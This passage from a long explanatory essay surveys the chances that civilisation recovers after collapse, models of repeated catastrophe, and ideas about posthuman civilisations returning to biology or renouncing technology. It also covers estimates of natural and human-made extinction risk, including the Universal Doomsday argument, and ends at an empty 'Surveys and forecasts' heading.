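Industry would also need energy, and a lot of coal remains, although people have already burned much of what was easiest to reach. MacAskill cites an estimate that the coal in surface mines held about 7,800 exajoules of energy in 2010, slightly more than the world obtained from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. The North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming alone held about 24 exajoules, over half of what the world used between 1800 and 1850. Rodriguez notes that in 2018 the mine produced twice as much coal as Great Britain did in 1850.

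Survivors could also use charcoal, water and wind. Most countries industrialised with coal, but MacAskill notes that Argentina and Brazil at first relied mainly on hydropower, oil and gas. But both countries could buy equipment from already industrialised countries, which the survivors of a global collapse could not do.

Sulphur would be harder to obtain than before, because miners have taken most of it from accessible volcanic deposits and chemists would have to extract it from pyrite by a more difficult process. Survivors could get metals more easily by melting down scrap from abandoned cities, even before they knew how to smelt ore.

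These supplies might not last through many collapses. *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that every civilisation uses the most accessible resources first and leaves its successor a harder start. Rodriguez likewise thinks there may be enough for one recovery, or a few, but is much less sure about many. One reader objected that scarcity mainly affects recovery, and that a civilisation which had recovered could reach the remaining deposits. That is a fair reply for ores deep underground, but less so for materials that earlier civilisations had scattered too thinly to collect.

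A posthuman civilisation might leave less coal than there is today, or almost as much if it had stopped burning coal. Its ruins might also be harder to learn from, since a survivor can see how a steam engine works by taking it apart, but not how a computer chip works.

### Estimates of recovery

Rodriguez puts the chance that humanity would regain a technological civilisation at between 97% and 99.99%. To reach this estimate, she first considers how long people would take to go from farming to industry. Her best guess is about 10,000 years, which is how long it took in our history. But it has happened only once. Some historians think that Rome and Song China came close, while others think that industrialisation needed a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. For a pessimistic case, she assumes that only one in ten re-runs of history would industrialise as soon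 as ours did, which gives an average of about 90,000 years.

She then guesses how much the remains of the old civilisation would speed things up:

| Influence | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Leftover materials, less the depletion of natural resources | × 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Books and artefacts | × 1.1 to 2 |
| Faster population growth | × 1.1 to 3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | × 5 to 10 |
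| Distrust of technology | × 0.9 to 1 |

Multiplying these factors makes recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast as the original rise of industry. Recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years on her best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic case.

She uses these times to estimate the chance that civilisation recovers before natural extinction. She takes the yearly chance of natural extinction to be 1 in 870,000, based on how long the genus *Homo* has existed. If recovery takes T years on average, and both events have a constant chance per year, the chance that recovery comes first is 870,000 / (870,000 + T). This is about 97% when T is 30,000 years and 99.99% when T is 110 years.

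The largest multiplier, for institutions and values, is also the least certain, and Rodriguez calls her view of it "very speculative". Without it, recovery might be only half as fast as the original rise of industry. The pessimistic average recovery time would then be about 165,000 years, and the chance of recovery would fall to 84%. The estimate also leaves out human-made dangers, such as weapons that survive the collapse.

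MacAskill reaches a similar view with less calculation, guessing that humanity would have about a 95% chance of recovery with accessible coal and 90% without it. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, also considers unrecoverable collapse unlikely, and summarises his own findings in a comment on the video *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?* All three estimate the chance of regaining roughly what people have now. A fallen posthuman civilisation would also have to regain levels of technology that nobody has yet reached.

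### Models of repeated catastrophe

A civilisation that recovers may collapse again. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore models the chance that humanity eventually settles other star systems, however many collapses come first. It uses Markov chains, in which a civilisation moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. The states are extinction, a struggle for survival, preindustrial society, industrial society, the time of perils, settlement of several planets and settlement of several star systems.

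In the simplest version, a civilisation has the same prospects after every collapse. In a "decay" version, its prospects worsen as coal, phosphorus and other resources run out. The most detailed version divides the time of perils into years of progress, so smaller setbacks count too. Suppose the risk of a major catastrophe is 0.2% a year and such a catastrophe would reduce humanity's long-term chances by a fifth. An economic depression that set technology back ten years would then add about 2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, reducing those long-term chances by about 0.4%.

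Arepo (2023), in *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, distinguishes the present time of perils from later ones. A rebuilt civilisation would have to survive its own version of the Cuban missile crisis to get back to today's level, and it would have little or no fossil fuel. But it would know of at least one earlier catastrophe, so it might be more careful.

*Two tools for rethinking existential risk* reports results for two sets of assumptions by the essay's author and one by David Denkenberger, who co-founded ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after global disasters. The table gives the chance of eventually settling other star systems.

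| Starting point | Author's pessimistic case | Author's optimistic case | Denkenberger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's civilisation | 38% | 70% | 62% |
| Industrial society after a first collapse | 25% | 69% | 57% |
| Preindustrial society after a first collapse | 22% | 59% | 45% |

On the pessimistic assumptions, which the author finds more plausible, a fall to preindustrial technology would do 44% as much damage to humanity's long-term prospects as extinction, compared with 17% on the optimistic ones. Since the inputs are guesses, the results mainly show how much the damage depends on whether recovery gets harder after each collapse. They don't test Bostrom's view about reversion, because in the models a civilisation that has settled several star systems is permanently secure.

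### Why collapse would not recur for ever

Bostrom thinks an endless cycle of collapse and recovery is improbable because it would need a cause that no advanced civilisation had a realistic chance of overcoming. An unlucky war or a foolish government would not be enough, because sooner or later some civilisation would avoid it. Resource depletion is harder to avoid, but it would not produce an endless cycle either, because each recovery would be weaker than the last until civilisation no longer became advanced enough to collapse.

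Survivors of one collapse would still have good reason to fear another. MacAskill imagines someone who gives 90% probability to a theory on which civilisation has a 1% chance of collapsing within a century of reaching today's technology, and 10% to a theory on which the chance is 40%. This person puts the overall chance of collapse at about 5%. After a collapse, their probability for the second theory rises from 10% to about 82%, and their probability of another collapse after recovery rises to about 33%. MacAskill notes that more realistic starting beliefs would change less.

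A cycle that must end could still last a very long time. If the combined chance of becoming posthuman or going extinct is 12% per century, the chance that civilisation is still in the human condition after 5,000 years is about 0.2%. If the combined chance is 0.1% per century, civilisation has about a 50% chance of still being in the human condition after 69,000 years.

### A worked example

To see how reversion and extinction interact, suppose a civilisation starts in the human condition and faces the same chances every century. The numbers are illustrative.

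| Condition at the start of a century | Becomes or stays posthuman | Becomes or stays human | Goes extinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10% | 88% | 2% |
| Posthuman | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% |

A human civilisation has a 12% chance per century of leaving its condition, including a 10% chance of becoming posthuman. Its chance of ever becoming posthuman is therefore 10/12, or 5/6. When a posthuman civilisation leaves its condition, it has a 10/11 chance of reverting to human conditions and a 1/11 chance of going extinct.

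Extinction is certain in the end, because neither condition is ever free of risk. Let q be the chance that it strikes while the civilisation is human. The civilisation has a 1/6 chance of dying out before it ever becomes posthuman. It has a 5/6 × 10/11 = 25/33 chance of becoming posthuman and then reverting, which puts it back where it started. So

q = 1/6 + (25/33)q

which gives q = 11/16, or about 69%. About 17 points of this come from civilisations that were never posthuman, and 52 points from civilisations that were posthuman and reverted. The remaining 31% of extinctions strike posthuman civilisations.

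The civilisation lasts about 34,700 years on average and is posthuman for 90% of that time. Most of the extinction risk falls in the other 10%, because the risk per century is twenty times as high in the human condition. In this example, reversion is dangerous mainly because it returns people to that higher risk.

| Centuries elapsed | Human | Posthuman | Extinct | Has ever been posthuman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
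| 1 | 88% | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 30% | 57% | 13% | 60% |
| 30 | 8% | 72% | 20% | 82% |
| 100 | 5% | 62% | 33% | 83% |
| 300 | 3% | 38% | 59% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 7% | 93% | 83% |

The chance that civilisation is posthuman at a given date peaks at about 72% after 30 centuries and then falls towards zero, while the chance that it has ever been posthuman levels off at 5/6.

The results also depend on how hard it is to rebuild. If a civilisation that reverted had a 1% chance per century of becoming posthuman again, instead of 10%, about 89% of extinctions would happen in the human condition, and the average lifetime would drop to about 15,300 years.

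Extinction would still be certain if the posthuman extinction risk fell from 0.1% to zero but the chance of reversion stayed at 1%. Every posthuman period would end in a return to the human condition, where the civilisation would have a 1/6 chance of dying out before becoming posthuman again. If instead the chance of reversion fell to zero and the extinction risk stayed at 0.1%, extinction would also be certain, but the average lifetime would rise to about 84,000 years.

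The civilisation has a chance of lasting forever only if both dangers decline. Suppose each falls by a tenth with every century of posthuman life and returns to its original level after a reversion. A civilisation that becomes posthuman then has about a 90% chance of staying posthuman permanently. One that starts in the human condition has about an 81% chance of never going extinct, and nearly all extinctions happen in the human condition.

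If the dangers declined too slowly, permanent survival would be impossible, but reversion might still take a very long time. For example, each danger could be divided by the number of centuries since the civilisation became posthuman, so that the chance of reversion was 1% in the first century, 0.5% in the second and 0.33% in the third. Every posthuman period would then eventually end, but about 90% would last longer than a million years.

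## The view that an advanced civilisation might choose to return

A posthuman civilisation might also give up its way of life on purpose, or drift away from it because another way suited its members better. Most writers who take this idea seriously are interested in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) and want to know why astronomers see no trace of civilisations much older than ours. They usually describe a return to biology, which would not necessarily restore human conditions.

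### Ćirković on what follows the machines

Many SETI writers treat machine intelligence as the last stage of development. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of astronomy Steven Dick proposed that we may live in a "postbiological universe", where culture has produced artificial minds that have replaced biological ones. Milan Ćirković once wrote along similar lines. In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, he and Robert Bradbury suggested that postbiological evolution might be the seventh great stage in the history of life, and that the needs of computation would shape it more than Darwinian selection would.

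In *Post-postbiological evolution?*, Ćirković (2018) asks whether the postbiological stage is final. He starts from the common assumption that technology and culture will soon replace the biological processes underlying human life, whether through uploading, merging people with machines or a singularity. He notes that hardly anyone has considered what might come afterwards. He argues that in a broad range of these scenarios the trend would reverse, and postbiological beings would reintegrate with the living universe, which by then would include far more than cells and ecosystems, until nobody could tell the products of culture from the natural environment.

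He compares this to an expanding Klein bottle, a closed surface with only one side. It resembles a bottle whose neck stretches, passes through the bottle's wall and joins a hole in the base from within. An ant could walk from what looks like the outside to what looks like the inside without crossing an edge. Similarly, culture seems to leave nature behind but returns to it by continuing along the same path. Because the bottle expands, culture returns to a larger nature than the one it left.

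The image clarifies the idea but is not evidence for it. Ćirković had examined one possible mechanism earlier, in *Permanence*, a paper about Karl Schroeder's novel of the same name. In Schroeder's picture, a species can last for hundreds of thousands of years when its body suits its home planet. Technology lets it live on many planets, but this is less stable. Over a very long time, the inhabitants of each planet adapt biologically to it and eventually lose even the ability to make tools. Nobody chooses this change, which would take them past the human condition to something like prehuman life.

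Schroeder's mechanism needs natural selection to act on the settlers for many generations, but posthumans could slow or stop that process. If a generation lasted 500 years instead of 25, ten thousand generations would take 5 million years instead of 250,000. People who edited their own genes could avoid evolving this way at all.

Ćirković's other work makes a voluntary return harder to explain. *Against the Empire* (2008) argues that becoming postbiological would remove most biological motives, so we shouldn't assume that advanced civilisations must keep expanding. But beings without biological motives might also feel no longing for bodies, in which case they would need a practical reason to go back.

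### What could count as evidence

If old civilisations blend into nature, astronomers should find few ancient machines still running, and so far they have found none. They would also find none if civilisations hardly ever arose or always died out early. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) adds that rapid growth may be unsustainable, in which case fast-growing civilisations would have collapsed and the survivors would have spread too slowly to reach us. Astronomers would expect to find nothing under any of these explanations, so the lack of findings gives little reason to prefer one over another.

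Abandoned machinery would be more informative. Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022), in *The Case for Technosignatures*, point out that technology can outlast its makers, and that solar collectors on an airless moon might remain detectable for hundreds of millions of years. Finding many such relics but no working machines anywhere would suggest that technological stages tend to end. Astronomers could not tell from the relics whether the builders had died out, lost their skills or merged with their surroundings. To identify a merger, they would need something like living worlds around several stars that shared an improbable biochemistry, which would suggest that somebody had designed it.

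Even then, people might not recognise what they saw. Wright and colleagues warn that unfamiliar technology could pass for a strange natural phenomenon. They also cite Schmidt and Frank's finding that, millions of years from now, the Earth's rocks will still record a great disturbance in our time but will hardly show that technology caused it. Decay can therefore make culture look like nature even without reintegration. If reintegration were complete in Ćirković's sense, outside observers could not detect it, and could only hope to detect a civilisation that was still reintegrating.

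### Scharf's argument from energy

In the Aeon essay *Where do minds belong?*, the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf (2016) offers a practical reason for machines to turn back. He first sets out the usual case for machine succession, which is that machines could endure long voyages between stars, copy themselves perfectly and redesign themselves for a new world in a single generation. Afflictor's *Is Biological Intelligence Really A Universal Dead-End* quotes this case at length.

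His doubt is about energy. According to figures from the essay quoted in *Miracle?* (Kanigan, 2016), a human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a machine built with 2016 technology would need roughly the output of China's Three Gorges Dam to hold one uploaded mind intact. Uploading all 7.3 billion people then alive would take at least 140,000 petawatts, about 800 times the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere. That is 19 billion watts per person, nearly a billion times what a brain uses.

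*Where Will Our Intelligence Take Us, or Take Us Over?* (2016) summarises the argument that machines that had spread through their galaxy might therefore find it worthwhile to adopt an improved form of biology. They would then depend on suitable environments again, so they might lose interest in expanding and abandon their greatest feats of engineering. Scharf also imagines people turning away from machines towards "a quieter but more efficient, organic existence". The subtitle of his essay suggests that intelligence may have been moving back and forth between biology and machines for aeons.

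Scharf's billionfold gap is for copying a brain in detail. A machine that only had to think as well as a brain might need far less power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, performs about that many at low precision on 700 watts, which is 35 times the power a brain uses. The gap is therefore a problem for uploading humans, but hardly for machines designed from scratch.

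The brain still has some energy advantage over AI. According to The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, a live conversation with a chatbot takes at least 100 times the power of a whole brain, and only a small part of the brain is busy with the conversation. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* that the brain is still orders of magnitude more energy-efficient at learning and adapting over a lifetime.

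But the brain's 20 watts leaves out the body that carries it, which needs about 100 watts of food. Crops store only about 1% of the sunlight they receive, so growing that food takes at least 10,000 watts of sunlight. A 20% efficient solar panel would turn the same sunlight into 2,000 watts of electricity, 100 times the brain's power. By this measure, the chatbot and the person already need roughly the same power. The person may also want heating, transport and hospitals, and Kemp's figure for the average European's energy use comes to about 11,000 watts.

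How long machines would remain less efficient than brains depends on why brains are efficient, which the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta treats as an open question. If brain-like performance depends on the special properties of living cells, engineers who want to match it will have to combine computing with synthetic biology, much as Scharf's argument requires. Otherwise, they can keep using silicon and copy a few features of the brain.

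Machines could gain efficiency by running at temperatures too cold for cells, which need liquid water. The least energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature, so a computer at 30 degrees above absolute zero could in principle use a tenth as much as one at room temperature. Today's chips and brains both use far more than this minimum, but a very advanced civilisation might come close to it. Ćirković and Bradbury expected advanced civilisations to move outwards to the colder regions of the Galaxy for efficiency, whereas Scharf expects them to return to biological form for the same reason.

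Efficiency may also not be a machine civilisation's highest priority. According to an essay in Nautilus, neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while transistors switch billions of times. An article in Scientific American argues that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of organic brains but not of electronic computers. A civilisation with plenty of energy might choose to use more of it to think faster. Even at Scharf's 19 billion watts per mind, the Sun's total output could power twenty thousand trillion minds. Energy efficiency would become decisive only once a civilisation was using nearly all the energy it could collect, because minds that needed less could then outnumber the rest.

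### A biological civilisation can still be posthuman

Suppose Scharf is right, and 5 trillion machine minds move into engineered bodies that live for 2,000 years and seldom suffer. They would no longer be postbiological, but they would still be posthuman, because they would meet at least three of Bostrom's criteria and one is enough. The argument from energy does not imply that they would have to accept short lives or ordinary intelligence. Living tissue can be advanced technology. In 2025, for example, the Australian company Cortical Labs began selling a computer that contains human neurons.

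A return to biology need not end expansion into space. *Where Will Our Intelligence Take Us, or Take Us Over?* suggests that good enough engineering could let us take whatever our biology needs with us to other worlds, although this might take countless generations.

Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, separates technology from posthuman powers even more sharply. He defines civilisation as a set of technologies that help intelligent beings to exist, think and explore. For example, writing makes up for weak memory, and telescopes for weak eyes. An "unlimited intellect" with perfect memory, boundless senses and no risk of death would need no such technologies. Vinn presumes that every successful civilisation eventually creates beings close to this ideal, and that they then abandon technology because they no longer need it.

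However, no physical being could be unlimited. Memory takes up matter, thought uses energy, and even an immortal being might want technology to deflect an asteroid. Vinn also describes the absence of alien technology as "evidence of maturity", but it would also be absent if the galaxy were empty.

| Proposed return | What the civilisation gives up | Would it be in the human condition? |
|---|---|---|
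| Scharf's return to biology | Machine bodies, and perhaps expansion | Only if it lost its posthuman powers as well |
| Ćirković's reintegration | Any visible boundary between culture and nature | Not necessarily, since its surroundings could supply those powers |
| Vinn's outgrowing of technology | External tools | No, because its members keep their powers |
| The drift in *Permanence* | Technology and finally toolmaking | Only on the way to a prehuman condition |
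| Renunciation | The use of posthuman technology | Yes, if enough people give up enough of it |

### Joy, Bostrom and the difficulty of renouncing technology

The most direct way for a civilisation to return voluntarily to human conditions is to give up advanced technology. The best-known advocate of this, Bill Joy, called it "relinquishment", though he was thinking of technologies that nobody had built yet. He hoped that scientists would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and that governments would check compliance as they do under arms treaties, but on a much larger scale. The American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons encouraged him.

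Most of the world's governments later joined a treaty banning biological weapons, but the Soviet Union, which had helped draft it, secretly expanded its own programme after signing.

Bostrom considers relinquishment as a possible reason for technology to level off below the posthuman level, and finds four difficulties:

- Enough people must turn against innovation to halt a process that now looks unstoppable.
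- The decision must bind every country and every underground movement.
- It must hold for tens of thousands of years and beyond.
- Whatever creates and enforces it must not itself make life posthuman, as mind control or constant surveillance might.

He is asking about people who have never been posthuman. A civilisation that is already posthuman seems less likely to find the will to return, because its members would be giving up something they have. For example, a person who expects to live another thousand years would die within decades of stopping life-extending treatment. Dissatisfaction might still spread, perhaps among people who found such long lives empty, but there would be less of it in a civilisation where suffering was rare.

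Universal agreement matters less for a return than for a plateau. One secret laboratory could end a plateau by developing the forbidden technology, but a civilisation could return even if some people refused, because most of Bostrom's criteria for posthumanity concern averages or majorities. If people who kept a life-extending treatment lived 1,400 years on average and everyone else lived 80, life expectancy would drop below the 500-year threshold once fewer than about 32% of people kept it. If the civilisation met none of the other criteria, it could return to human conditions with almost a third of its members still living for centuries.

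Such a mixed society might be unstable. The posthuman minority would have more knowledge and longer memories than their neighbours, and could come to rule them or persuade them to become posthuman again. If the civilisation occupied several star systems, distance would make the decision to return even harder to enforce.

A return does not have to be permanent either. A civilisation that lived in human conditions for a single century would still have reverted. Bostrom's tens of thousands of years are required only for staying in those conditions. If each generation of 25 years had only a 1% chance of overturning the decision to live that way, the decision would have less than a 2% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

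People often cite Japan's retreat from guns as an example of a renunciation that lasted. The Tokugawa shoguns restricted military guns for a long time, helped by peace at home and little contact with foreigners. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes this as a return to swords by a country that had some of the largest stocks of firearms in the world. "Giving up" is too strong, because later historians have found that villagers kept many guns to scare animals off their crops. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed within a few decades.

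Enforcement is the hardest problem. A posthuman civilisation could probably make renunciation work far better than we could, for example by building a superintelligent guardian that prevented anyone from reviving the old technology. But people living under such a guardian might still be in a posthuman condition, even with 80-year lives and wooden ploughs, because their world would depend on an immensely powerful machine. If they dismantled the guardian, they would again have to rely on every later generation to uphold the decision. Destroying all the records would help, but they would lose knowledge they might need in an emergency.

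### Simplifying to survive

Temporary retreats from technology are much more common than lasting ones. Wright and colleagues credit the anthropologist Kathryn Denning with the observation that societies have often made a "technological downshift" after a catastrophe, becoming less technological until circumstances improve, and they call this a common and healthy adaptation. Denning (2006) earlier examined how general assumptions about societies on Earth shape conjectures about alien ones. The belief that technology can only advance is one such assumption.

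Cuba downshifted in the early 1990s, when cheap Soviet oil stopped arriving and farmers replaced many of their tractors with oxen. The country kept its hospitals and universities, and farmers could use tractors again when they had fuel. A posthuman civilisation short of energy might likewise prefer a simpler life to the risk of a forced collapse.

A downshift is temporary by definition, which limits its use as a model of reversion. Wright and colleagues argue that people could redevelop lost technology, even from scratch, so a catastrophe short of extinction might only interrupt a technological age. Historians can also easily call a retreat healthy because the society survived it, but they would say that a society that simplified and then disappeared had collapsed, even though its people might have made the same choice.

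A posthuman civilisation could also save energy without returning to human conditions. Uploads could run at a hundredth of the usual speed, using roughly a hundredth of the power. A thousand-year shortage would then feel to them like ten years, and they would keep their population and technology through it.

### Hanson on insular groups

The economist Robin Hanson describes a cultural change that could happen without civilisation as a whole choosing it. Birth rates in most rich countries, and in many others, are too low to replace the population. Hanson argues that a shrinking world economy would produce far less innovation, and that the dominant modern culture may not change in time. Meanwhile, a few insular religious groups, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, have large families and shield their children from outside influence. If this continues, their descendants' culture will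 eventually replace the one that now surrounds them.

There are about 400,000 Amish in North America, and their number doubles roughly every 20 years. At that rate, there would be 8 billion Amish in under 300 years. Even if doubling took twice as long, they would reach that number in under 600 years.

But a group may have to change as it grows from 400,000 people to 8 billion. The Amish can farm and make furniture partly because other people run the hospitals, build the roads and defend the country. If the Amish were the majority, they would have to do these things themselves or go without. Many Amish men already work in shops and factories because farmland is expensive. Young people may also leave. A group with six surviving children per couple triples each generation, but it would grow by only 50% if half the children left.

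A civilisation could also change its culture without losing its technology. Ultra-Orthodox Jews generally accept modern medicine, and the Amish judge each invention by its effect on the community. Their descendants might keep much of the technology they inherited, although Hanson could reply that using technology is easier than maintaining the industries that produce it.

Hanson is writing about today's civilisation, so the change he expects would delay or prevent posthumanity instead of reversing it. Long lives would slow a similar replacement among posthumans. A modern population with half the births it needs to keep its size steady shrinks by half in about 30 years, once its age structure has settled. A population with a death rate of 0.2% a year would take almost 350 years to halve, even with no births.

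That would not be enough protection if a rival group could grow without limit. One million people who doubled every 20 years would outnumber a childless posthuman civilisation of a trillion in about 380 years. But by then they would number around 500 billion and could hardly feed themselves without the technology they had rejected. Uploads would not need food and could copy themselves in minutes wherever they had spare computers, so the fastest-growing group in a posthuman world might well be the one that used the most technology.

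## Does the evidence support any trend in extinction risk?

Humanity has not gone extinct, and there is only one humanity to observe, so nobody can count extinctions to see whether they are becoming more common. The closest thing to direct evidence is how long humanity has survived.

### The limit on natural risk

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this to estimate how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could be, including causes nobody has discovered yet. If the risk is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about 10%, so a risk that high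 is possible but unlikely.

The genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old, which lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000. Since this is an upper limit, the survivors of a collapse may have more time to rebuild before natural extinction than Rodriguez assumed when she used the figure.

Each percentage is the chance of surviving that long if the risk had a given value. The chance that the risk has that value is different, because it also depends on how plausible the value seemed beforehand.

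A species that died out early could not have made this calculation. If science always took 200,000 years to develop, every scientist would find at least 200,000 years of survival in their species' past, even if that survival had been extremely lucky. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tested four models of how a species becomes able to study its own history. In the simplest, the change has the same probability of happening every year. The limits in that model rise by less than a factor of two, however slow the change is on average, and the strictest rises only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

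The effect is small because species that survive a high extinction risk by luck would usually have developed science early. Suppose species typically die out within 1,000 years but typically take a million years to develop science. The few that develop science before dying out would do so after about 1,000 years on average, so they would have a much shorter history than ours.

The limits fail only if early science is almost impossible. If the yearly risk were 1 in 10,000 and science always took 200,000 years to develop, about 1 in 500 million species would survive long enough to develop it (the paper gives 1 in 200 million). Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors doubt that early science could be even less likely than that. People in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, but such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years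 ago, so its timing seems to vary a great deal.

Other species provide a better check, because their survival has little to do with whether humans became scientists. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. For mammals, the highest fossil-based estimate of extinction risk that the paper cites is about 1 in 560,000 per year.

### Why the limit does not cover human-made risk

If the risk has varied, the same method limits only its average over the whole period. A sudden rise at the end hardly changes an average over 200,000 years. If there had been no risk until 1945 and a risk of about 2.8% a year since then, the chance of surviving until now would be 10%, the same as with a constant risk of 1 in 87,000 a year.

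The decades since 1945 are also too short to reveal much about extinction risk by themselves. If the risk were 1 in 6 per century, Ord's estimate for this century, humanity would have had about an 86% chance of surviving the past 81 years. At a tenth of that risk, the chance would have been about 99%. Survival was likely at either level of risk, so it gives little reason to prefer one estimate over the other.

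Snyder-Beattie and colleagues nevertheless conclude that human-made risk is probably greater than natural risk. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural risk. Even one such crisis a century would add about three times as much risk over that century as nature would at the annual limit of 1 in 870,000. Both comparisons depend on Kennedy's impression of the odds and on the assumed one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction.

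This is moderate evidence that the hazard rose between prehistory and the twentieth century. It does not show whether the hazard has continued to rise.

Natural dangers may have changed too. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, reports Seth Baum's warning that humanity's long record of survival does not reflect how fragile modern civilisation is. An eruption that hunter-gatherers survived might do more harm to cities that depend on distant farms. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors accept that modern conditions can make natural dangers worse. But for a natural disease to carry a yearly extinction risk above 1 in 1,000, modern conditions would need to have made it at least fourteen times as dangerous, so people would be responsible for most of the risk.

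### What follows if risk never falls

Since past survival does not show where the risk is heading, some writers work out the consequences of different assumptions. Thorstad begins *High risk, low reward* with a Simple Model, adapted from Ord, in which the risk never changes. Every century of human existence has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

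V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

If extinction risk is 20% per century, the future is worth 4 times as much as the present century. At 1% it is worth 99 times as much, and at 0.1% it is worth 999 times as much.

In this model, reducing this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same whatever the risk was. Halving a 20% risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival, and survivors can expect 5 centuries of value, counting this one, so the reduction is worth half a century. Halving a 2% risk is worth the same, because it adds only 1 point but survivors can expect 50 centuries. Even a permanent reduction achieves little if the risk stays high. Lowering it from 20% to 18% in every century raises the value of the future only from 4 centuries to about 4.6. If the risk rose over time, the future would be worth less than the model implies.

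Like Sotos's model, this one treats the risk as known, so it tends to exaggerate the long-run danger. A reader of a post by Ismam made the same point about the use of Ord's estimates. Suppose the risk per century is constant and equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%. If we used only the average risk, about 10%, the future would be worth 9 centuries, but its expected value is about 500 centuries, nearly all of it from the chance that the risk is low.

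The uncertainty can also make a constant risk appear to fall. After ten centuries of survival, the chance that the risk is 20% would have dropped from 50% to about 10%, and a careful forecaster's estimate for the next century would have dropped from 10% to 2%.

### Who has to make the case

In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a blog post from December 2025, Thorstad argues that people who predict a large fall in risk must supply the evidence for it. The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that make the future enormously valuable require risk to be 10 to 20% this century, to drop within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or 100,000, and then to stay low without exception for a million years or more. Thorstad considers this combination of strong claims implausible from the start, and thinks the arguments for it are too weak to change that.

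The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replies that the hypothesis matters even if it is unlikely. For example, by Thorstad's own figures, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1 centuries in the Simple Model, but 160 centuries if the perils last two centuries and the later risk is 0.01% per century. Someone who gave the second possibility a 1% chance would value the reduction at about 1.7 centuries, 17 times as much as someone who ruled it out.

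Thorstad answers that the 1% needs an argument. There are countless strong claims about the distant future, and most must have tiny probabilities because they contradict one another. His example is a "time of carols" in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. Yetter-Chappell finds the time of perils far more credible than that, and says he chose 1% only to illustrate how expected value works.

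Yetter-Chappell is right that a small chance of lasting safety can dominate a decision. But his argument doesn't support the prediction that extinction risk will fall, because a fall with a 1% chance of happening is still very unlikely.

People who predict constant or rising risk must also give evidence, although their predictions need to hold for much less time. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity would have a 99% chance of dying out within 21 centuries. A prediction of lasting safety has to hold for thousands of centuries, through technologies and societies that nobody can foresee.

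### The Universal Doomsday calculation

Another approach is to infer humanity's prospects from how early in history we live. Suppose humanity will either die out soon or spread through space and produce R times as many people. If we think of ourselves as random members of the species, we would be very unlikely to be among the earliest people in a long history. According to the traditional doomsday argument, humanity will therefore almost certainly die out soon.

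*Universal Doomsday* (Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin, 2013) revises this argument for a universe with many civilisations. Both short-lived and long-lived civilisations have early members, so being early does not show which kind we belong to. But early members make up a larger share of all people if most civilisations die young. Our being early is therefore evidence that most do, which makes it likelier that ours will too.

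They suppose that a civilisation must survive N independent threats. For each threat, the fraction of civilisations that survive it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average is one half, so the chance of surviving all N is 2^−N before taking our early position into account. Afterwards it is roughly N!/(ln R)^N when R is large. With R at one million, their exact formula gives these results:

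| Number of threats (N) | Chance of survival beforehand | Chance after allowing for our early position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7% |
| 2 | 25% | 1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.02% |

The starting figures reflect ignorance, and they depend on how one divides up the threats. Counting war as a single threat gives a one-half chance of surviving it, while counting nuclear war and biological war separately gives a one-quarter chance of surviving both, although the world is no more dangerous.

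The final figures also depend heavily on how probable one thinks large numbers of threats are. Gerig and his co-authors assume that half of civilisations survive each threat, and they compare two probability distributions for N, both with an average of about three threats. The final chance of survival is about 2% if large numbers of threats are extremely improbable, but about 4 in a million if they are somewhat less improbable.

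The adjustment for our early position is also controversial. If we should think of ourselves as random members of all the people who *might* have existed, the adjustment disappears and the chance returns to 2^−N. The three authors disagree about this.

The calculation has no dates in it, so it can't show whether risk per century is rising. It also can't be evidence for a time of perils, because it in effect assumes one by supposing that any civilisation that survives the early threats becomes very large.

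### Surveys and forecasts

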